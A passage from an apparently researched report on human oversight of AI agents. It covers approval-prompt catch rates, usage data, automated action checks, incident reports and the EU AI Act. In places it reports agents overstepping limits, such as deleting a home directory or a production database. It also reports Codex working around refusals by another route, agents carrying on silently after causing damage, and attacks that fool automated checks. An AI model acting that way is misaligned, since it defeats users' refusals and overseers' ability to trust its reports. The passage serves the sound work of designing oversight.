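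Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so the misses were not simply a result of laziness. Much of this checking could not have exposed the defect, because people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, and only a test with a refund or a careful reading of the code would have revealed the mistake. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Requiring everyone to do one more check would probably have added little unless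 the requirement also directed them to the right part of the code.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they did one task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The defects also varied in difficulty, with 8% to 75% of people fixing them, but the difference between the two rates remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this.

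Overall, people did no better after an obvious failure than before it. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. This makes the 9.1% hard to interpret, because if alertness had simply worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39%. The correct task may have reassured them so much that they checked less than usual. The low figure may also be chance, since the six people would fix at most one of 11 defects about once in 30 tries if they had a 39% chance of fixing each. The comparison is also less clear because everyone had already seen the agent fail by the second round. This is therefore at most weak evidence that alertness fades after a single success.

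The evidence for a change between rounds is stronger, because it comes from the whole group. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done, including any silent defects they had missed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect when they found evidence of it. One participant had been sure that all three solutions were right, and began looking for traps after learning that one had failed.

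Practice may explain part of this improvement, since there was no comparison group that did the second round without seeing their results. But the airport screeners who saw planted threats also soon learned what they had missed. An agent's users seldom find out what they missed that quickly.

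## Records and interviews from agents in everyday use

People who use Claude Code for their own work approve 97% of its prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026 and suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex. These users had their own projects at stake, unlike the 1,053 testers in the company's experiment. But nobody planted dangerous commands among their prompts, so the figures do not show how many harmful actions users approved.

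### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness when most requests are harmless. Users who refuse 3% of prompts may have stopped every harmful action or almost none. More than 3% of prompts would have to be harmful for the rate alone to prove that users miss harmful actions, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a rough idea of how rare serious requests are. It used a model to classify about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% were classified as irreversible. Someone who refused every irreversible action and allowed everything else would approve more than 99%. Irreversible actions are probably more common among the actions agents ask permission for, since agents can do much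 of their harmless reading without asking. Still, a careful user could easily approve 97% of requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also make fewer requests worth refusing, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of prompt.

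The 39% figure shows that users do reject some of what the agent shows them. It doesn't show that they would refuse more actions if prompts were rarer, because plans differ from prompts in more than how often they appear. A user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent has not started the task. And people often choose plan mode because they want to look at a plan.

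Users are also more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about a single command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan is mostly about what to do, while a prompt to run a command is usually about a detail the user has left to the agent. This is a reason to put dangerous steps in the plan where possible, but it is only weak evidence of how people would treat a rare prompt for a single command.

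### Permission given in advance

Many actions never produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule that allows one test command does little harm, but most of these rules are much broader. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which can delete files or send data. If both are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection prompts offer.

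A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, so the 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see. Some of these users chose to keep the prompts, which should raise the refusal rate. Others may be beginners who haven't found the settings.

These habits limit what a more demanding prompt could achieve, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose users with prompts on catch harmful commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and harmful commands are equally common in all sessions. If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, users stop about 10% of harmful commands overall. A prompt that made people think hard enough to catch half of them would do better as long as users kept it on in at least a fifth of sessions. But it would also make users spend more time on every acceptable request.

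Anthropic says that Gusto, which uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because fatigue from permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The automated action check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were false alarms.

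### Harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

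Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares among all sessions could be quite different. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions contain serious unrequested harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions will contain such harm. If they flag 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the share will be 2.4%. They could flag more sessions in auto mode if people gave the agent longer jobs there, and longer jobs more often contained something harmless that looked suspicious.

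Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so some may have used manual approval specifically for work that could cause serious harm. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. If people trusted auto mode with their most ambitious projects, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

Actions in manual mode can also run without anyone seeing them first, because a user's broad standing rule can let a Python command run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores such rules and checks the command. Anthropic does not say how many of the harmful actions ran under such a rule. The comparison may therefore be a fair guide to how people use manual mode in practice, but not to how well they catch harmful actions when they read the prompts.

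The grading could also have favoured auto mode. If the grading model, like the check, sometimes mistook a vague remark for consent, it would have counted some harmful actions in auto mode as requested and left them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic could address this by having people grade a sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each came from.

### How oversight changes with experience

The more people use Claude Code, the more they let it run. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

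Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would therefore add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder was less impressed by the same figures, writing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

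The reasons for the interruptions partly support both readings. In 32% of cases, people stopped the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information, which suggests that they were following the work. In 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. People were mostly steering the work, and stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons Anthropic lists.

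A person can also interrupt an agent without having watched it closely. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They relied on cues such as an unusually long running time. Such cues can reveal an agent that has been stuck in a loop for ten minutes, but not one that quickly deletes something.

Anthropic's averages also don't show that the same people switch off the prompts and interrupt the agent. Some experienced users may do one, and some the other. The study covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would have been less likely to use it that much, so the figures may partly reflect who keeps using it heavily rather than how individuals change. Experienced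 users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Agents sometimes bring the user back into the task by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It usually stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases) or to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), and in 11% of cases it sought approval for an action. Such questions direct attention to something only the user can settle, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure, so an agent that is confident `data_old` is junk will not ask about it.

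Human oversight seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Among agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. People may still oversee an agent that prompts them less often, but the oversight that replaces those prompts is better at catching an agent going in the wrong direction than a sudden, irreversible mistake.

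### What developers read and what they skip

Usage records show what people clicked, but not what they looked at before clicking. In summer 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions, where they could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
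|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They take more care over unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Developers already pay more attention to riskier actions, without help from the agent. They were more willing to approve actions that only read files, stayed within clear limits or ran in an isolated environment. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights or access to sensitive data, and 23.4% said they would never let one delete files.

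These are self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers found through professional contacts and online communities. People may not keep to their stated limits when a request arrives. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules later approved many actions they had ruled out.

Time pressure can override all of this. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. A third became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, which fits the idea that people take more care when they feel at risk. Nearly a third of respondents paid less attention once an agent had done well several times.

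Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers similarly adjusted their checking to the stakes. Developers let agents run freely on prototypes, but one read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. This seems a reasonable way to use limited attention. More worryingly, some also checked less when the work was beyond their expertise. One described having to trust the agent about unfamiliar software libraries: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" A prompt that required an explanation would not have helped much there, because the developer lacked the knowledge to give one.

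Twelve of these 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had little reason to watch. In the later survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The two answers are compatible if people interrupt mainly when something obvious goes wrong.

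Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent from doing what the user objects to. One of Salerno's interviewees, a developer, refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route avoided what they had objected to. A user who refuses one command to delete a directory because of what is in it has not told the agent to leave the contents alone. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose whether to rule out a single action or a whole approach.

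### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is shell shorthand for that directory.

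In 40% of the reports of harm and attacks that showed whether the user could recover, some or all of the affected data was permanently lost. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair.

The researchers identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31 (including a few of the same reports), the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains, so the developers who say they take extra care over deletions would have no reason to do so here.

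Zhong and colleagues have no category for users who saw the relevant facts and approved anyway. Such cases may be uncommon, but people may also be reluctant to admit in public that they clicked without reading. These reports can't show how often agents damage files, since nobody knows how many sessions went well. But they do suggest that many users got no prompt, or one so inadequate that closer attention wouldn't have helped.

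People noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people don't report damage they haven't found. Security researchers supplied the cases that the affected users never noticed, most of which were thefts of passwords or keys. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so its own account would not have alerted anyone.

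Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, so the user reviews them once their effects are visible. The agent can see what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. While the agent works, YoloFS prompts the user only about access that could do immediate harm, such as reading a private key, which can't be undone.

In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and they involved the user less. In the `data_old` case, the developer could see the deleted files in a list at the end and restore them, but would still have to read the list. The system also cannot recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

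### Browsers that required someone to watch

A few products have required users to stay and watch the agent work. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a "watch mode" that required close supervision of the browser agent on sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, OpenAI kept the mode in Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, which paused when the user became inactive. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a similar pause in its Atlas browser, meant to ensure that users were watching when the agent acted on sites such as banks.

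OpenAI has since withdrawn these products. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* states that the agent is no longer available and that the Operator website has closed. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

The current cloud browser, by contrast, can continue after the user has closed their computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as making a payment. By default it also asks before visiting a new website, though users can have a model review the address instead. The page lists no watch mode and gives no reason for the change.

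OpenAI's help pages also give no figures on how many mistakes people caught while watching. Pausing when the user is inactive checks only that somebody is there, as a sensor on a steering wheel does. The overseers in Tang's experiment watched Operator work and still often fell for manipulation when their judgement was needed. They knew they were in a study, so people at home may do worse, although having their own money at stake would give them more reason to look.

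Some actions need to require confirmation even when a user has granted standing permission, since a user who has allowed everything would otherwise never be asked. Anthropic's browser extension lets a user allow all actions on a site, but according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the agent still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, or granting authorisations. OpenAI also separates permission to use a website from approval for consequential actions there.

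Answering a confirmation request takes less of the user's time than watching the agent's whole visit to a bank's website. But the user may get the request on a phone, without having seen any of the steps that led to it. If the agent has chosen a flight on the wrong day, the user can't catch the mistake from a payment request unless it shows the date.

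## When an agent should require attention

An approval prompt costs the user something every time it appears, but it prevents a loss only when the action is harmful and the user refuses it. An agent should therefore ask when the loss that a prompt averts, on average, is greater than what the prompt costs:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *T* + *W* + *A*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, which is far higher for deleting a directory than for running a test. The catch rate, *c*, depends on who reads the prompt and when, so a designer who measures it on the first prompt of the morning will overestimate it for the fiftieth. *L* is the loss that a refusal would prevent, totaled across everyone who would bear it. Even if a command to delete files looks alarming, *L* is only ten minutes' work if a backup can restore them in that time.

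On the right, *T* is the value of the time the user spends on the prompt, including the time needed to return to other work. *W* is the expected loss from wrong refusals, which is the chance that the action is acceptable, times the share of acceptable actions the user refuses, times the loss from each such refusal. *A* is the expected loss from reduced attention to later prompts. If a harmless prompt makes the user slightly less likely to refuse the next harmful action, *A* is that drop in the catch rate multiplied by the chance and size of the later loss. Designers can easily overlook *A* because the damage occurs at a later prompt.

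The rule compares asking with letting the action run. Blocking the action, or making it reversible, may be better than either.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Each harmful action costs $50,000, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. If nobody checks the actions, the expected loss is $1,000 a day.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of an agent's actions, two a day, account for 89% of the harm. The agent could prompt for every action, with the user spending five seconds on each prompt and catching 5% of harmful actions. Or it could prompt only for those two, with the user spending a minute on each and catching 17%.

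| Per day | Prompt for all 200 actions | Prompt for the riskiest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss among the actions shown | $1,000 | $890 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 17% |
| Loss averted | $50 | $151 |
| Cost of the user's time | $17 | $2 |
| Net gain | $33 | $149 |

*A* can matter a lot, for example if the agent also prompts the user about the other 198 actions. Those prompts would avert about $5.50 in losses a day but take $16.50 of the user's time. They would also lower the catch rate on the two riskiest actions from 17% to 5%, which would add about $107 a day to the expected loss.

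The two catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, early and late in a session, and the 89% comes from the company's automated action check. Everything else is hypothetical, including the assumption that a model could find 89% of the harm by flagging only 1% of actions.

The hypothetical harm rate is probably too high. It implies a $50,000 loss every 50 days, and few companies would keep using such an agent. Prompting for every action costs more than it saves when fewer than one action in 30,000 is harmful, while the threshold for risk-targeted prompting is about one in 760,000.

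Nobody has shown that people catch 17% of harmful actions when prompts are rare, and Yan's experiment gave no sign that fewer, better-chosen prompts make people stricter. But even if the catch rate stayed at 5%, risk-targeted prompting would avert about $44 of harm a day at a cost of $2.

Risk-targeted prompting ranks lower if the model is bad at identifying dangerous actions. At the catch rates in the table, the actions it flags must account for at least 21% of the harm for risk-targeted prompting to come out ahead. It also falls narrowly behind if people who see every prompt still catch 17% of harmful actions while spending five seconds on each prompt. Larger losses do not change the ranking, since risk-targeted prompts avert a bigger share of any loss and take less time.

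The table also leaves out mistaken refusals. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of prompts, which would be six a day here. If all six were mistaken, and each wasted more than about five and a half minutes, prompting for everything would do more harm than good.

A model that can find 89% of the harm might be more useful if it blocked the flagged actions instead of asking the user, who approves five of every six harmful actions. Each day, blocking would avert $890 of harm but also stop about two acceptable actions. It would still be better than asking unless each wrong block cost more than about $370, or six hours of the user's time. This assumes that the agent does not cause the same harm in another way and that the user does not override the block out of habit.

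Asking could be the better choice when the user has relevant knowledge. At $200 per wrong block, it would be better if the user caught more than about 55% of harmful actions.

### When to ask during a long task

Some mistakes are easy to correct but spread through the rest of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should pause so that its user can find such mistakes. They first watched eight people check agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. People usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

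Suppose an agent takes 16 steps of ten seconds each and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three, which saves two minutes. If the mistake comes in step 15, the early check saves nothing. Zhou and colleagues built a model that weights these outcomes by how likely the agent is to fail at each step. It works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimize expected total time.

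In a test of the model's schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

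This supports pausing early in work that the user can still correct. An agent that has to reformat 300 invoices could show the first three before it continues. But Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule only with checking at the end, and six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had good reason to check. They also assumed in their model that users who check will recognise a mistake, but in the preliminary study, people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

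The model measures only time, so an email to the wrong person counts as a step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent seems. For an irreversible action, that check has to come when the user can see the final details but before the action runs.

### Comparing the alternatives

A designer can also make harm less likely or less costly, and most ways of doing so take less attention than a prompt.

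| Option | Where it fits best | Effort for the user | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Changes to files or records with earlier versions | Noticing the damage in time | Payments, sent messages and leaked data |
| Restricted environment | Access that the task does not need | Setting the limits and adjusting them | Harm within the limits |
| Automated action check | Frequent actions whose danger shows in the command or its target | Little, until it blocks something | Facts that only the user knows |
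| Plan review | Misunderstood goals | A few minutes before work starts | Steps that the plan omits |
| Risk-targeted prompt | Rare, irreversible actions that the user can judge | A decision each time | Dangerous actions that the model rates as routine |
| Re-entry of a key fact | Mix-ups over a person, place or amount | Seconds to minutes | Facts that the user copies or does not know |
| Planted errors | Measuring people who review many items | Time spent on false cases | People who review only a few |

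Undo should usually be the first safeguard, because it reduces the loss without using any attention. Whether an action is reversible depends on what it affects, not on how technical it looks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a single click can confirm something destructive. A shell command is often easier to inspect afterwards, though it can affect far more files. An agent that prompted for every command but never for a click would interrupt its user for some harmless actions and miss some destructive ones.

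Restricted environments make many questions unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced two features built on them, which reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal testing, according to learn-anthropic's summary of the work. In the worked example, that would leave 32 prompts a day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the company's argument for setting fixed limits on files, network access and execution rather than relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. It also describes failures that led Anthropic to revise those limits, including some that occurred through network routes the agent was allowed to use.

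An agent can still do damage inside its limits. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and one that can write to a project folder can damage the code there. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its settings allowed it to write to live systems during development work. Limits also tend to widen. Wang and colleagues note that users keep adding permissions by clicking "always allow", while products offer no principled way to narrow them again. It would help if permissions expired at the end of each task.

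Wang and colleagues have two objections to leaving the decision to an automated action check. The first is that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the checking model in the same way. This risk varies by product. In the Trajectory Labs tests that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's automated reviewer, and none succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

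Their other objection, about facts that only the user knows, applies to only some of what the user leaves unsaid. A machine can look up some missing facts, and Anthropic's check now detects whether a code repository is public and whether a command might discard uncommitted work. Other facts exist only in someone's memory, such as why a colleague created `data_old`. Those are worth asking a person about, and "what is this directory for?" would be a better question than "allow?". Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%.

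Wang and colleagues also base their argument on existing products, none of which, among the 21 they examined in April 2026, relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made its check the default, though Claude Code still goes back to asking the user for approval after the check repeatedly blocks actions.

Planted errors mainly measure attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or retraining. Like planting threats at airports, planting errors works best with people who review many items. If a reviewer catches half of all errors and the employer plants 20, the measured catch rate could easily fall between 30% and 70%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to spot a reviewer who has stopped reading, but too few to rank reviewers against each other.

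### Scratch files, a new supplier and a production database

An agent should not ask before it deletes temporary files that it created itself. Suppose one such deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and the user needs ten minutes to restore the file. Even a user who caught every mistake would spend five seconds answering each prompt to save an average of 0.6 seconds.

Valuable files can look like scratch files. An agent can keep a record of what it created during the session and delete only that. It did not create `data_old`, so it should move the directory to a holding area instead. The holding period has to be longer than people take to notice that something is missing. A 30-day holding period would not save the customer records if a colleague first looked for them after three months.

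A payment to a new supplier is harder to reverse. Suppose an agent reads an invoice for $8,000 and prepares a transfer. A spending limit can cap the loss, but an automated check can't compare the bank details with those of earlier payments, because there are none. The user may know whether anyone ordered the goods, and can check the account number by phoning the supplier on a number from the contract.

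Here the agent should require the user to enter the account number from that independent source. If the user copies it from a fraudulent invoice, the check will pass and the money will go to the fraudster. Suppose re-entry takes two minutes and prevents 40% of wrong payments, the same reduction as in the hospital trial. Re-entry is then worth the time if more than one payment in 1,600 is wrong. For a later payment of $40 to the same account, the threshold would be one in eight. The agent should therefore require re-entry for the first payment and whenever the bank details change, but not for each monthly payment.

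A change to a production database can be high-stakes and only partly reversible. Restoring a backup can bring back the old records, but it may also erase orders that customers have placed since the backup was made, and it cannot recall emails sent with the wrong details. Anthropic advises reviewing such changes personally, but this will help only if the reviewer sees more than the command.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to correct some customers' addresses. The agent should start without write access to the live database. It can run the change on a copy and count the affected rows. Before seeing the count, the developer can enter the number of rows they expect to change. A developer who enters 12 and then sees 48,000 has a clear reason to stop. If the developer approves the change, the agent can make a fresh backup and receive write access for that change only. This design borrows from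 re-entry and cognitive forcing, but researchers have not yet tested it on agents.

The developer also has to know enough about the database to form an expectation. If they don't, the agent should send the request to someone who does. Waiting for that person is reasonable when the change corrects old addresses, but less so when the database has failed and the delay keeps a service down.

### Friction and the user's skill

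A rule that evaluates one prompt at a time leaves out the user's long-term skill, which is central to Mitchell and colleagues' argument for friction. They add that beginners may never acquire the skill, and they answer three objections.

One objection is that agents' effects on people are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that a person evaluates a search result but has to authorise an agent's action, often while a long plan is already running. These differences make adapting harder, but people may still be able to learn which actions deserve attention. Developers already report taking more care over deletions than over reading files. Some of the evidence that people lose ability is also indirect, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in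 people who wrote essays with a language model.

Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools, such as a display that groups related changes. But they argue that an explanation helps only someone who can assess it, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. Hossain's experiment supports both sides, since better information helped but people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

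The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with human aims that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. That is a good reply to anyone who trusts the agent, but Anthropic's case for auto mode does not depend on trusting the agent. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating checks that require no judgement.

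Anthropic's position has a related weakness. The company advises people to review production changes personally, which takes skill, but its default setting gives them less reason to use that skill. If the check handles nearly everything, they will have had little practice by the time an important change arrives.

More prompts would be a poor remedy, because approving a database change gives people little practice at making one. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular work without AI, which fits the problem better. Parasuraman's volunteers noticed more failures after ten minutes doing the job by hand, although the benefit faded. An hour a week without the agent would cost $60 at the worked example's rate, plus any work the agent would have done in that time. That seems reasonable for the few people who must be able to repair a live database, but not for everyone whose agent deletes scratch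 files.

Users' preferences matter too. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who risks only their own files can reasonably make that choice. When customers would bear the loss, the organisation that holds their records should set minimum checks that employees cannot switch off. Anthropic lets a company's administrators lock the permission mode or disable auto mode.

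Anthropic also keeps some friction for the most dangerous actions. Its check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user requests it. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic therefore agrees with Mitchell and colleagues more about these actions than about ordinary ones. They still disagree about how much of the remaining work a person should have to think about, and neither has tested whether demanding prompts preserve a user's judgement over months.

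### Blame for a bad approval

A prompt also leaves a record that a person approved the action. If the agent then destroys something, its maker or the user's employer can point to that record, so a company has a reason to add prompts even when they prevent almost no harm. In the worked example, a prompt with a 5% catch rate leaves 95% of the harm in place, and the record shows that a user approved every harmful action that went through.

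It is fair to blame a user for approving an action only if they could have judged it. To do that, they need the relevant facts, enough knowledge to understand them, time to read them and the authority to refuse. A developer who sees only the name `data_old` doesn't have the relevant facts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight and mostly lack the means to carry it. They want organisations to choose overseers with suitable expertise, remove targets that reward fast approval, and keep overseers separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved.

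In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. When most people make the same mistake, the design is a more plausible cause than one person's carelessness, and the company that chose the design was better placed to foresee the mistake. But a user who switches off every check on a live database, or overrides a specific warning about it, bears more of the responsibility.

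Employers could try to show that their reviewers are careful by recording how long each review takes and how often reviewers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues propose such measures, among others, but warn that they amount to workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to score well. A reviewer who knows that the employer times each review can leave the prompt open for a minute while doing something else.

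### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include some systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, and adding human oversight does not take it out of the high-risk class. An agent sold for ranking job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one sold for tidying up code would probably not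 be.

None of these oversight duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. For AI built into the products covered by Annex I, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

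*Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to risk, which allows prompts targeted at riskier actions. It does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to requiring friction for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must verify it separately, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

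The article also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this requires making awareness possible, not preventing the bias. The duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and depends partly on how their organisation works. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills. A person who uses an agent privately is not a deployer under the Act.

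Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, and in a case such as hiring, people may not agree on what that is. They suggest that the Act's accompanying technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests of compliance ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias. Ordinary approval prompts might pass such a test even if the people reading them refused only 14% of dangerous actions. An experiment with planted errors would reveal this low refusal rate, at least for decisions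 where the regulator knows which answer is wrong.
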